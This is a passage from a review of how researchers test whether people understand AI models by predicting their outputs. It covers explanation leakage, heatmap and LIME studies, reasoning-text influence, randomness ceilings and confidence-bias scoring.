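Half the questions in Hase and Bansal's test were about the film-review network's mistakes, although the network was wrong only about one time in five. Their accuracy figures therefore don't show how often people would predict the network correctly in normal use.

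Researchers can avoid the problem by choosing a task where people's existing beliefs don't help them. The mushroom study used the labels "Type 1" and "Type 2" instead of "edible" and "poisonous". Baer and colleagues used artificial graphs whose class depended on whether there was a peak or a valley at one spot. The rest of each graph had random bumps of similar size, so people couldn't tell which one determined the class without the highlighting.

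Luck can strongly affect scores on short tests. Someone who guesses on 20 yes-or-no questions will get 13 or more right about 13% of the time. So a score of 65% is weak evidence that any one person understands the model, though an average of 65% across fifty people would be strong evidence that some of them do.

### When the explanation gives away the answer

An explanation leaks when it reveals the output that people are supposed to predict. The forward task, as Doshi-Velez and Kim first described it, had this flaw. One popular method, LIME, displays the model's estimated probability for each label, so a person who sees a LIME explanation of a case can read the answer. Hase and Bansal found three earlier studies that asked people to predict the same cases that the explanations covered. In their own forward test, Hase and Bansal avoided leakage by explaining one set of cases and testing people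 on another. Baer and colleagues kept the highlighting visible during their test, but it marked only the location of the decisive stretch, not whether it was a peak or a valley.

Leakage is harder to avoid with written explanations, because a good reason often contains the answer. One question was what marathon runners who push themselves too hard are prone to, and the choices were "passing out", "death" and "exhaustion". The model's explanation was "if you are running too hard, you are likely to be exhausted", so anyone could pick the model's answer without reading the question.

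Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, proposed a score that takes this into account. An observer predicts the model's output three times, from the input alone, from the explanation alone, and from both together. If the observer is right from the explanation alone, that explanation counts as leaking. The researchers then calculate the benefit of the explanations separately for the leaking and non-leaking groups:

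benefit = accuracy with input and explanation − accuracy with input alone.

The leakage-adjusted score is the simple average of the two benefits.

Suppose that 80 of 100 explanations leak, and that the observer is right 60% of the time in both groups from the input alone. With the explanations, accuracy rises to 100% for the 80 that leak and drops to 50% for the 20 that don't. Overall accuracy rises from 60% to 90%, a gain of 30 points. The leakage-adjusted score is the average of the two groups' changes, +40 and −10, which is 15 points, or half the overall gain. Scoring the groups separately also shows that the explanations that don't leak misled the observer.

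Hase and colleagues tried the score on explanations for a standard language task, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. With explanations from one model, the observer's accuracy was 99.97%, but the adjusted score was only 4.3 points. With another model's explanations, accuracy was 93.7% and the adjusted score was −15.8, because the explanations that didn't contain the answer tended to mislead. Explanations written by people scored 4.3 after adjustment and leaked the answer about 97% of the time. Leaking the answer doesn't necessarily make an explanation bad, but high accuracy doesn't show that the explanation taught the observer anything.

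If 97% of explanations leak, the other 3% still determine half of the adjusted score, so a few unusual cases can change it a lot. The observer in these experiments was a language model standing in for a person. When three of the researchers did the observer's task for 600 cases, their judgments of which explanations leaked correlated with the language model's at 0.53, but their adjusted scores for individual cases correlated at only 0.29.

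Leakage also affects people's ratings. Online workers rated explanations on a five-point scale, and the best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation gave away the answer. The adjusted scores did not correlate well with the ratings. A reader may find an explanation clear simply because it leaves no doubt about the output.

### Five kinds of explanation compared

Hase and Bansal's study was the first to combine separate test cases, a baseline, balancing for the model's mistakes, and a requirement to answer every question. It covered two types of data, the film reviews and a set of census records from which a network predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The researchers compared five kinds of explanation:

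- LIME approximates the model near one input with a simple formula and shows the weights of the five most important words or attributes.
- Anchor gives a rule, such as the presence of a certain word, under which the model will very probably keep its prediction.
- Prototype shows the known example that the model finds most similar to the input, along with the features that make it similar.
- Decision Boundary shows a series of small edits that lead to an input with the opposite label.
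- Composite combines the other four.

The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. The researchers excluded three and tested ten a second time with different data and a different kind of explanation, for a total of 39 user tests. These tests produced 2,166 responses, 1,103 to forward questions and 1,063 to counterfactual ones.

The table shows the change in people's accuracy, in percentage points, after they saw the explanations. The first two columns of figures combine both types of question, and the last two combine both types of data.

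| Explanation | Film reviews | Income records | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Decision Boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only two of these changes were statistically significant, the 11.3 points for LIME on income records and the 9.5 points for Prototype on counterfactual questions. Both estimates have a margin of error of almost 9 points either way. The table contains twenty comparisons, so we would expect about one to look significant by chance even if none of the explanations had worked. Neither result would pass the stricter threshold statisticians use to allow for this. The study provides stronger evidence that most of the explanations had at most modest effects than that these two worked.

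Accuracy on counterfactual questions rose with all five explanations, but accuracy on forward questions barely changed on average. People answered both types twice, so if practice had helped much, forward scores should have risen too. The counterfactual gains more likely came from people seeing the explanation next to the question, whereas in the forward test they had to remember it. Hase and Bansal suggested something similar about Prototype.

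Counterfactual questions also showed why some explanations fail. The network gave a positive label to "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" and a negative one to an edited version in which "bittersweet" became "teary" and "human" became "devoid". After people saw explanations, only 7 of 13 responses were correct. Anchor's rule was that the word "bittersweet" made the label positive, which doesn't help once the word is gone. No reviewer would write the edited sentence, so people may also have been unsure how to interpret it.

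### Whether the ratings predicted the benefit

Participants also rated each explanation from 1 to 7 in answer to "Does this explanation show me why the system thought what it did?" LIME and Composite received the highest ratings for both types of data. For income records, Composite averaged 5.10 but raised accuracy by only 0.3 points. People may have liked it because it contained the most information.

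Hase and Bansal tested whether people's ratings of explanations predicted how much the explanations helped them. They compared each rating with whether the person answered the matching counterfactual question correctly. For film reviews, the chance of a correct answer changed by between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points when the rating rose from 4 to 5. For income records, the range was −2.6 to +5.3.

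These ranges include zero, so the study provides no evidence that ratings predict which explanations help. But they also include effects large enough to matter, since 5 points for each step on the scale would add up to a big difference between a low rating and a high one. Hase and Bansal acknowledge that they have not ruled out a relationship. Their rating question was also about why the model labelled the original sentence as it did, and a person could correctly judge that an explanation shows this and still not know what the edit would change.

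### Heatmaps over pictures

Colin and colleagues tested six ways of drawing heatmaps, also called saliency maps, on three pairs of image categories. They collected data from 1,150 people online and, after screening, analysed about 240 people for each pair. Each person studied five pictures with the model's output, predicted the output for seven new ones without heatmaps, and repeated this twice more with new pictures. The researchers divided the accuracy of people who trained with heatmaps by the accuracy of those who didn't, so a result above 1 means the heatmaps helped.

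The first model had learned to tell huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass, instead of the animal. With Grad-CAM heatmaps, people reached 84% accuracy by the last session, compared with 63% for the baseline group, and the overall ratio was 1.34. Two other heatmap methods, Occlusion and SmoothGrad, also had a significant benefit.

The second model distinguished two families of leaves that look alike to a non-botanist. Three methods, not including Grad-CAM, helped with this model, with ratios of 1.11 to 1.13. The method that had tied for last place on the wolf model was among the best on this one.

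No heatmap raised accuracy above the baseline for the third pair, two species of fox that a widely used image network often confuses, with ratios ranging from 0.90 to 1.00. The fake heatmaps scored 0.95, 1.02 and 0.94 on the three pairs, so having something extra to look at didn't help on its own.

Colin and colleagues then tried to find out why heatmaps helped with some pictures but not others. They started with faithfulness, which they measured by removing the pixels that a heatmap marked as important and checking how much the model's score fell. More faithful heatmaps were, if anything, slightly less useful.

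Another possibility is that heatmaps show which part of an image the model uses but not what it detects there. People can work out the rule about snow once they learn that the background matters, but learning that a fox's ear matters doesn't tell them which ear shape belongs to which species. In support of this, the researchers found that heatmaps were less useful when the highlighted areas of the two categories looked more alike.

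They came up with this explanation after seeing the heatmaps fail, and they had only three pairs of categories to check it on. Another difference is that the wolf model's mistakes followed from one simple rule about the background, while the fox network's mistakes may not follow any rule a person could learn from 15 pictures.

### What recent studies have added

In newer tests, researchers put more effort into finding out how people arrive at their predictions. In the *CoAX* study, random guessing best fitted the answers of 14.2% of participants, even though the researchers had already excluded 165 people who failed a comprehension check. Guessing can make an average misleading. If 14% of people guess and are right half the time, and the rest are right 80% of the time, the average is about 76%, but that doesn't mean everyone understood the model slightly less well.

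Some people also misread the explanations. Participants who saw only how important each attribute was sometimes looked for patterns in the importance bars and ignored the attributes. Participants whose bars also showed a direction did not make this mistake. A low score can therefore come from a format that people misread.

The best kind of explanation depends on the data. In *Rules or Weights?*, 340 people made forward and counterfactual predictions. Weights helped most with wine, where each attribute pushed the AI's output fairly steadily in one direction, and rules helped most with mushrooms, where the pattern was less regular. People did worse on counterfactual questions than on forward ones. The researchers suggest this may be because people had to reason backwards from the output to a change in the input. But a random guess is also more likely to be right on a forward question with two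 possible answers.

Because human tests are slow and expensive, researchers increasingly use language models in place of participants. However, a language model may predict the output without using the explanation, a problem that *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) examines. In Hong and Roth's study, a language model's predictions agreed with people's on only about 60% of the yes-or-no questions.

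That study also measured people's confidence, and the result is among the clearest examples of people feeling they understand a model better than they do. When people also saw GPT-4's own explanation of its first answer, their average confidence in their predictions rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 14 more correct answers in 700, which may be due to chance.

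The reasons people gave for their predictions help explain this. They did best when the explanation stated a rule that also applied to the new question. Sometimes the explanation only supported a prediction they would have made anyway, which could have raised their confidence without changing their answer. In other cases, a convincing detail led them to change a correct prediction to an incorrect one. For example, one person read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and concluded that GPT-4 would judge police work to be dangerous.

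## Does predicting a model's output show that a person understands it?

Researchers favour prediction as a test of understanding largely because it is easy to mark and people can take it without technical vocabulary. Baer and colleagues add that predicting an AI is a minimal requirement. If an explanation can't help people predict a simple AI in a laboratory, it is unlikely to improve their decisions in practice.

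But people who understand a system can usually do more than predict it. *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (Speith, Crook and colleagues, 2024) sorts the abilities that go with understanding into six groups. Its running example is an AI system that ranks job applicants.

| Ability | What a person can do with the hiring system |
|---|---|
| Recognising | Read the output, for example see that an applicant came tenth |
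| Assessing | Notice when a ranking is unreasonable |
| Predicting | Anticipate how the system will rank an applicant |
| Intervening | Change an application, or the system, to get a different ranking |
| Explaining | Describe what led to a ranking or how the system works |
| Designing | Specify the parts of a system that would meet given requirements |

The groups are ordered roughly from less to more demanding, though a person can have a later ability without an earlier one. For example, an engineer may be able to explain how the system reached a ranking but know too little about the job to judge whether the ranking is sensible.

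Predicting comes fairly low in this order because people can learn it just by watching. A recruitment consultant who has seen hundreds of applicants go through the system may predict its rankings well without knowing what causes them. Getting an applicant a better ranking usually takes some knowledge of what to change, and explaining requires putting that knowledge into words. A good prediction score is therefore evidence of one form of understanding, and researchers interested in another have to test it separately.

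Speith and colleagues accept that people can seem to have an ability without understanding anything, for example through lucky guesses. They reply that a lucky guess isn't really a prediction, and that researchers can detect luck by asking about a range of changed cases. This deals with luck, but someone could still pass with a wrong idea of the model that happens to give the right answers.

*Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) objects that people can carry out a process without understanding what lies behind it. It draws on the Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which someone who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. A lender could follow a printed decision tree to the right output every time without knowing why debt comes before income in the tree. Prediction tests measure only whether the lender knows what the model will do, so they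 can't show that the lender understands it if understanding also requires knowing why.

### People who could predict the AI but not state its rule

Baer and colleagues invented the rule that their simulated AI followed, so they could check whether people who predicted its output could also say how it worked. Under this rule, a peak at the decisive spot on a graph meant Class A and a valley meant Class B. People needed the heatmap to find that spot.

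Participants predicted the class of 20 graphs, seeing the AI's answer after each, and then predicted 20 more without feedback. The researchers made a heatmap less correct by sliding the highlighting sideways, so that part of it covered a meaningless stretch of the line. After the test, participants described the pattern they thought the AI used.

| Correctness of the heatmap | Average accuracy on the test | People who stated the rule |
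|---|---|---|
| 100% | .690 | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | .625 | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | .544 | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | .525 | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would give an accuracy of .5. When the heatmap's correctness fell from 100% to 85%, the data are compatible with a loss in accuracy of 15 percentage points or with no loss. Accuracy was clearly lower at 70% correctness, but not clearly lower at 55% than at 70%. Baer and colleagues interpret this as a threshold, below which further errors in the heatmap make no difference. However, accuracy at 70% was already so close to guessing that it could not have fallen much further.

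Of the 51 people with fully correct heatmaps, 23 scored at least .8, which means they got 16 or more of the 20 test graphs right. Only 12 of these 23 stated the rule correctly. Nine named a wrong pattern and two reported no pattern. Luck can't account for the scores of these 11 people, because someone who guesses has only a 0.6% chance of scoring that high.

They may have learned a different rule that works nearly as well. Someone who checked whether the line rose at the start of the highlighted stretch would usually have been right, because a peak begins with a rise. They might then have described an upward trend, which the researchers counted as wrong. Others may have learned to recognize the pattern without being able to describe it. A single open-ended question can't distinguish these possibilities.

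Twelve of the 14 people in the same group who stated the rule scored at least .8, so nearly everyone who knew it could use it. In the 85% group, only 8 of the 17 who stated the rule scored that high. Knowing to look for a peak or a valley helps less when part of the highlighting is in the wrong place. Some of the 17 may also have known less than their answers suggested, since the researchers could count a brief mention of "peaks" as correct.

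The participants also rated five statements about the explanations, including whether they understood how the AI worked. Across all four groups, the ratings correlated strongly with each other (.65 to .83) but only weakly with test accuracy (.24 or less). Ratings reflected accuracy only in the group with fully correct heatmaps, and even there the correlations with accuracy were .28 to .43. In the 55% group, 37% of people agreed that they understood how the AI worked, though the group's average accuracy was barely above guessing.

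Within the fully correct group, ratings correlated weakly with accuracy among people who scored at least .8 (.21 to .33) and hardly at all among the rest (−.15 to .10). Correlations usually shrink when a group is split by score, because the people in each subgroup are more alike. Each subgroup also had fewer than 30 people. Still, these data provide no evidence that people who predicted poorly could tell they lacked understanding.

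### Right answers for the wrong reasons

How often people predict a system's behaviour well with a wrong idea of how it works seems to depend on the task. *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (2026) compared people's ideas of an algorithm's objective with its actual objective. People whose idea matched completely predicted 97.5% of the algorithm's behaviour correctly, and those with a close match predicted 90%. But 8% of all participants scored 80% or more with an idea that had little or no relation to the actual objective. In Baer and colleagues' group that was shown fully correct heatmaps, 22% scored 80% or more without stating the rule, though some of them may have known it.

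The same study suggests that people rarely fail to apply a rule they know. In all but one version of the task, most participants misunderstood the objective, so finding the rule was a bigger problem than applying it. This may not hold for more complicated models. A person can know exactly which calculations a neural network performs but be unable to do them by hand, so they would score low on prediction despite considerable understanding.

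People can also predict a model's output correctly by assuming that it will repeat its earlier answer, as some of Hong and Roth's participants did. This worked when the new question was nearly the same as the old one, and it didn't require understanding GPT-4's reasons. It helped less when a condition changed. One participant, who had read that a dealer could buy a Boeing 737-800 "if all conditions align", could not tell what GPT-4 would say under different conditions. To detect this shortcut, researchers need questions on which the model reverses its answer.

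People who know the subject can predict a model's answers without understanding the model, as may have happened with the film-review network. This becomes a bigger problem as models improve. If a model answers 99% of questions correctly, only the 1% it gets wrong can show whether a person who knows the subject also knows where the model fails.

On subjects where the model is better than the person, low prediction scores can be just as misleading. A chess player can't predict every move of a stronger program without playing as well as it does, but may still know its style, its strengths and the positions it handles badly. In such cases it makes more sense to ask people where the model will succeed than exactly what it will output.

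In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024), participants saw how a language model answered one question and reported whether this changed their beliefs about how it would respond to another. According to the paper, a model can beat another on every question and still be less useful if people rely on it for questions it can't answer.

### Predicting an AI and deciding with its help

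People may also be able to predict an AI's output when a researcher asks them to, but not think about how the AI works when they make a decision. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues compared the two situations in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (2020). They showed people photographs of 24 plates of food, and a simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of each plate's nutrients. The AI explained its judgments either by showing four similar plates or by listing the ingredients it had recognised.

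In one experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's decisions. In another, 102 people made their own decisions about the plates. Of these, 65 saw the AI's recommendations with explanations, 19 saw recommendations alone and 18 had no AI. The table compares the two kinds of explanation.

| | Similar plates | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the AI: accuracy | .64 | .64 |
| Predicting the AI: trust in it, from 1 to 5 | 3.55 | 3.40 |
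| Deciding with its help: accuracy when the AI was right | .78 | .81 |
| Deciding with its help: accuracy when the AI was wrong | .63 | .48 |
| Deciding with its help: trust in it, from 1 to 5 | 3.44 | 3.68 |

People predicted the AI equally well whether its explanations showed similar plates or listed ingredients, but when they made their own decisions, those who saw similar plates were better at rejecting the AI's mistakes. Most people predicting the AI (62%) preferred the version that showed similar plates, while most of those making decisions (63%) preferred the one that listed ingredients. People who made decisions rated their understanding about the same with both explanations, so these ratings did not reflect the difference in catching mistakes.

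Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people have to study an explanation to predict an AI's output but can make a decision without reading it closely. A small follow-up gives some support. When 11 people made the decisions while thinking aloud, eight preferred the similar plates, as people in the prediction experiment had. Thinking aloud may have made them pay more attention to the explanations.

One weakness of the prediction test was that participants could have scored .75 by always assuming the AI was right, because they knew the true fat content of each plate and the AI was right 75% of the time. They averaged .64, and only about .40 when the explanation was wrong. Few participants seem to have learned enough about the AI for it to affect their decisions. The experiments are good evidence that a prediction test can miss differences that matter in practice, but they don't show what would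 happen with people who had learned to predict the AI well.

### Predicting what a language model will say

Researchers first limited their tests to yes-or-no questions and choices between two replies because nobody can predict a chatbot's exact words. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) proposed measuring counterfactual simulatability, which is how well people can use a model's explanation of one answer to infer its answers to related questions.

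For example, GPT-4 answered that a BLT, a bacon sandwich, was hard to get in Casablanca because people in Morocco don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect the same answer about pork belly, but GPT-4 answered that pork belly was not hard to find.

To apply the measure, the researchers had language models write related questions, and people then judged what answer, if any, the explanation implied for each one. They could use common knowledge to fill gaps in the explanation. The researchers dropped the questions for which the explanation implied no answer, and calculated two scores from the rest:

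precision = the share of questions on which the implied answer matched the model's actual answer

generality = 1 − the average similarity between the questions.

An explanation about people in general covers more varied questions than one about people in Morocco, so it has higher generality. Precision on the yes-or-no questions was about 80% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now old models. It fell from 83% to 38% when the researchers made a model justify the answer it had not chosen, so the measure detects bad explanations. Yet precision was almost uncorrelated (about 0.02) with how plausible people found the explanations, even though people agreed moderately with each other about plausibility (about 0.38).

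Precision measures the explanation more than the reader's understanding of it. The person who expected GPT-4 to repeat its answer about pork reasoned well but was wrong because GPT-4 was inconsistent. The same can happen in any test that uses a model's own explanations, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean people misunderstood what they read.

*Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* describes a way to score longer outputs part by part. Annotators checked whether each thing that GPT-4 Turbo described as important in its explanation appeared in its response to a new input. On average, 81% to 89% of these things appeared in news summaries and 51% to 59% in medical suggestions, depending on how the researchers prompted for the explanation. The medical figures are less certain because the method often divided those explanations into parts incorrectly. The annotators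 could see the new response, so they were not predicting anything.

### The limit that randomness sets

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. Suppose a model answers "yes" 80% of the time. A person who knows this should always predict "yes", and will be right 80% of the time on average. Nobody can do better except by luck. For a whole test, the highest accuracy that anyone can expect is

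ceiling = the average, across questions, of how often the model gives its most common answer.

If a model always gives the same answer to half of the questions and splits 80 to 20 on the other half, the highest expected prediction accuracy is 90%. A person who knows the model perfectly can still score lower. For example, someone who tried to copy the variation by predicting the less common answer one time in five would be right only 68% of the time on the 80-to-20 questions (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2).

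To estimate the ceiling, researchers have to run the model many times on each question. Ten runs are too few, because even a model that answers at random would give its more common answer about 6.2 times out of ten on average, so the ceiling would look like 62% instead of 50%. Once researchers have a good estimate, they can put it in place of the 1 in the usual correction for guessing:

corrected score = (accuracy − chance) / (ceiling − chance).

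If chance is 50% and the ceiling is 80%, someone who predicts 70% of the answers correctly has a corrected score of 0.67. Without the adjustment for the ceiling, the score would be 0.4, which would understate what they know.

Researchers can also ask people how often the model will give each answer, which gives credit to those who know that its answers vary. Or they can switch off the randomness by having the model always choose the most likely next word, but people are then predicting a model whose answers vary less than those of the chatbot they normally use.

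### Predicting how a chatbot will behave

In some recent studies, people predict a chatbot's manner instead of its words. In *Neural Transparency* (2025), participants saw a chatbot's system prompt, the standing instructions that shape its behaviour, and predicted how strongly it would show various traits. Their predictions correlated with the measured levels for all 15 traits that the researchers could analyse, so they had a fair idea of which prompts would bring out a trait. But they expected the chatbot to show more of the desirable traits and less of the undesirable ones, such as flattery, than it did.

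Experience with the chatbot may not correct such errors. In *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (2026), people without any visual aid predicted a chatbot's behaviour from its system prompt, talked to it for ten minutes and then judged its behaviour again. Their errors were about as large afterwards. The chatbot's behaviour also shifted during the conversation, especially when it was instructed to play a role, which would make it harder to judge. But the shifts can't fully explain the errors, which were similar whether the researchers compared people's judgments with the behaviour at the start, at the end or on average.

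### Telling which steps of the reasoning mattered

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, and readers may feel they have watched the model work out the answer. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether readers can tell which sentences in this text influenced later ones. Using two open models' reasoning on 15 school maths problems, they deleted one earlier sentence at a time and had the model write a later sentence again, with the randomness switched off. If the new sentence had a different meaning, the deleted one had influenced it.

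The 80 participants, all with university degrees, answered 50 questions. Each question asked which one of four sentences had influenced a later sentence, and gave a hint about what the model wrote without the influential one. People chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody scored above 48%. On the 25 questions where at least half of the participants agreed, the most popular choice was right about 40% of the time. People who expected to do well did no better than others (the correlation was −0.09).

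Accuracy was 38% for one model and 21% for the other. Guessing would give 25%, so a lower score means that people were drawn to sentences that had no influence. A problem about a man who runs 60-metre sprints suggests why. The later sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters", and a reader might naturally choose the earlier sentence that gave this distance. But deleting that sentence changed nothing, probably because the problem also gave the distance. The influential sentence was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step". Without it, the model planned its approach instead.

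People may therefore have been looking for the source of the information, while the researchers measured what made the model write one sentence rather than another. Both are reasonable meanings of influence, so the difference in definition may explain part of the low score. The models also solved all 15 problems correctly, so anyone who could do the maths could have predicted every final answer. These readers would have scored nearly full marks on a test of predicting those answers, although they could hardly tell which sentences had shaped the text between the problem and the answer.

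## What does a bias score say about overconfidence in understanding a model?

A researcher can check for overconfidence by asking people who take a prediction test how often they expect to be right, then subtracting their accuracy from that figure. The resulting bias score depends partly on how well people know the limits of their understanding, but also on the test cases, the confidence scale and luck.

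### Three scores from the same answers

Suppose a model answers yes or no, and participants A and B each predict its answer in ten cases. After each prediction, they say how sure they are that their prediction is right.

| Case | A's confidence | A's result | B's confidence | B's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | right | 80% | right |
| 2 | 90% | wrong | 80% | right |
| 3 | 80% | right | 80% | right |
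| 4 | 80% | right | 80% | wrong |
| 5 | 80% | wrong | 80% | wrong |
| 6 | 70% | right | 60% | right |
| 7 | 70% | wrong | 60% | right |
| 8 | 60% | right | 60% | right |
| 9 | 60% | wrong | 60% | right |
| 10 | 60% | wrong | 60% | wrong |

The formula for the bias score is

bias = mean confidence − accuracy.

A was 74% sure on average but got 50% right, so A's bias is +24 percentage points. B was 70% sure on average and got 70% right, so B's bias is 0.

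Absolute accuracy is the same difference without its sign:

absolute accuracy = |mean confidence − accuracy|.

Absolute accuracy is useful when researchers average over several people, because errors in opposite directions don't cancel out. If one person is 20 points overconfident and another is 20 points underconfident, their average bias is 0, although both misjudged themselves. Their average absolute accuracy is 20. The name is confusing, because a lower number means a better match between people's confidence and their understanding.

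The Brier score compares each statement of confidence with what happened in that case:

Brier score = the average of (confidence − result)²,

with confidence written as a proportion and the result as 1 for right and 0 for wrong. A perfect score is 0. In case 2, A was 90% sure and wrong, which adds (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. A's ten cases add up to 3.00, so A's Brier score is .300, and B's is .240. Anyone who says 50% every time scores .250, so A would have done better by never claiming to know anything.

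B's Brier score was only slightly better than .250, even though B had no bias. B was right in three of the five cases they were 80% sure about and four of the five they were 60% sure about. Their average confidence matched their overall accuracy, but they were more often right when they were less sure. Gamma measures this ordering error directly. If B had said 70% every time, the bias would still have been 0 and the Brier score would have been .210.

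The Brier score also depends on how hard the test is. A person whose stated confidence always equals their true accuracy, but who can't tell which answers are right, will score accuracy × (1 − accuracy) on average. This is .21 for someone who is right 70% of the time and .09 for someone who is right 90% of the time. A group may have a lower Brier score only because its questions were easier.

Ten cases are too few to judge one person by any of these scores. Someone who can predict 74% of a model's outputs will still predict five or fewer out of ten correctly about 9% of the time, so A may have been well calibrated but unlucky.

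### Putting confidence and accuracy in the same units

Ratings from 1 to 7 can't be used to calculate bias, even if we convert them to percentages, because the people giving them weren't estimating their share of right answers. Any conversion would also be arbitrary: the loan study's average rating of 4.75 becomes 68% if we divide it by 7, but 63% if we treat 1 as 0% and 7 as 100%.

Two percentages can be just as hard to compare. When Baer and colleagues showed people fully correct heatmaps, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, and average accuracy was 69%. With the least correct heatmaps, 37% agreed and accuracy was 52.5%. Subtracting accuracy from agreement gives −10 and −15.5, but these differences don't show that people were underconfident, because agreement is a percentage of people and accuracy is a percentage of predictions.

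The simplest solution is to ask "How many of the ten will you get right?" A person who predicts seven and gets five right has a bias of +2 out of 10, or +20 percentage points. Noushad, Van Gerven and de Bruin (2024), in *Exploring the use of metacognitive monitoring cues following a diagram completion intervention*, asked optometry students a similar question. The students read texts about causes and effects and estimated how accurately they would answer questions on them, in steps of 20 from 0% to 100%. But the ends of the scale were labelled "not at all confident" and "fully confident", so a student who chose 60% may have meant that they expected to get 60% of the answers right or that they felt fairly confident about all of them.

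People also need to know what they could score by guessing. On a yes-or-no test, someone who understands nothing should expect to get five out of ten right. If they estimate zero, they will probably look underconfident by about 50 percentage points, although they judged their understanding correctly. For the same reason, a researcher who corrects the test score for guessing has to correct the estimate too.

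A bias score can also depend on when people estimate their test scores. Bol and Hacker report that people usually estimate more accurately after a test than before it, when they have to guess what the questions will be like. An estimate made beforehand is closer to the feeling a lender has when deciding whether to rely on what they know about a model, while one made afterwards also includes what the lender learned from trying the questions.

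Researchers must also decide how to treat people who say they don't know. In *Metacognitive Monitoring of Text Comprehension*, Mirandola, Ciriello and colleagues (2018) had 245 Italian schoolchildren each answer 24 questions about two texts and then mark every answer as correct, incorrect or unsure. Their bias score was the number of answers a child thought were correct minus the number that were correct, divided by 24. Typical readers in primary school were underconfident (−0.09) when "unsure" did not count as a claim to be correct and overconfident (+0.22) when it did. Counting each "unsure" as half a claim would give about +0.07 for these children and zero for those in secondary school.

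### How the test cases change the score

The lender in the earlier example believes that a model rejects applicants whose debts exceed 60% of their income, when the limit is really 40%. Suppose the lender is 85% sure of every prediction. They will be wrong about every applicant between the two limits and right about all the others.

| Applicants between 40% and 60% | Accuracy | Bias |
|---|---|---|
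| None of ten | 100% | −15 |
| Two of ten | 80% | +5 |
| Six of ten | 40% | +45 |

The lender has the same belief and the same confidence in each row, so whether they score as underconfident or badly overconfident depends entirely on which applicants the researcher chose. If the researcher draws cases at random from everyday use, the bias score at least describes everyday use. A test with extra borderline cases, or extra cases where the model makes mistakes, will make people look more overconfident than they normally are.

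The confidence scale can add to this effect. When a model has only two possible answers, researchers often use a scale from 50% to 100%, because a person who is less than 50% sure of "yes" should answer "no". Average confidence then can't fall below 50%, so a person who is right half of the time can't have a negative bias. If a group of people who know they are guessing mostly mark 50% but occasionally mark 60% for no particular reason, the group will look overconfident.

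A confidence scale that starts at 50% can inflate bias scores substantially. On the questions that Hong and Roth's participants got right only 36% of the time, even people who marked 50% throughout would have had an average bias of +14. A scale from 0% to 100% avoids this floor, but a person who marks 30% on it has rated the other answer as more likely, which suggests that they misread the question.

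At the other end, someone who gets everything right can't look overconfident on either scale. These limits may partly explain the hard-easy effect, which Bol and Hacker describe as students' tendency to be overconfident on difficult questions and underconfident on easy ones.

Difficulty also complicates comparisons between explanations. Suppose two groups see different explanations of a model and are both 75% sure of their predictions on average, but one group is correct 70% of the time and the other 55%. Their biases are +5 and +20. The better explanation helped people predict the model, but it didn't change how they judged themselves, since both groups were equally confident. Reporting average confidence and accuracy alongside the bias lets readers see this.

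### Estimates of one's own score with an AI's help

Most studies that apply this method to AI ask people to estimate how well they did with an AI's help, which does not measure how well they understand the AI.

He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, gave 249 people logic questions and let them change each answer after seeing an AI's advice, which was right four times out of six. After six questions, the participants estimated how many they had answered correctly. The estimate minus the actual number is a bias score, and the researchers also used its absolute value. They found that 101 people overestimated their score. Some participants could see which parts of the text had most influenced the AI's advice, but their estimates were no more accurate.

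In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), 246 people used ChatGPT to work on 20 logic problems from the US law school admission test. On average, they estimated that they had solved 16.50 but had actually solved 12.98, a bias of about +18 percentage points. Everyone in the experiment used ChatGPT, so the result can't show whether using AI made them overconfident.

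A second experiment included a group that worked alone, and offered everyone a bonus for accurate estimates.

| | With ChatGPT (245 people) | Alone (207 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated score out of 20 | 17.13 | 13.62 |
| Actual score out of 20 | 13.31 | 9.71 |
| Bias | +3.82 | +3.91 |

People overestimated their scores by almost the same amount with and without the AI. ChatGPT raised the average score by 3.60 and the average estimate by 3.51, so as a group people allowed for its help almost exactly. The overconfidence seems to have come from the logic problems or from the people themselves.

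The participants also rated their confidence in each answer on a 100-point slider from "unsure" to "certain". Those who worked alone averaged between 73 and 78, but estimated that they had solved only 68% of the problems. Their bias is about +20 points based on their estimates, and at least +24 if we read the slider as percentages. It isn't clear that we should, because the slider didn't mention percentages. Bias scores from two studies are hard to compare if one uses confidence in each answer and the other uses estimates of the total.

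One question in the earlier experiment was about the model. After the test, participants estimated how many of the 20 problems ChatGPT would have solved on its own. Their estimates averaged 17.74, while ChatGPT averaged 13.65 over 100 runs. The estimates vary too much to all lie between 0 and 20, so some people must have entered numbers above 20, which inflated the average. But the estimates from participants who scored 14 or 16 themselves averaged about 18 and showed no sign of such entries, so people seem to have overrated the model by about four problems. This is a mistake about the AI, but only about how good it is. Someone could estimate the total correctly without knowing which problems the AI would get wrong.

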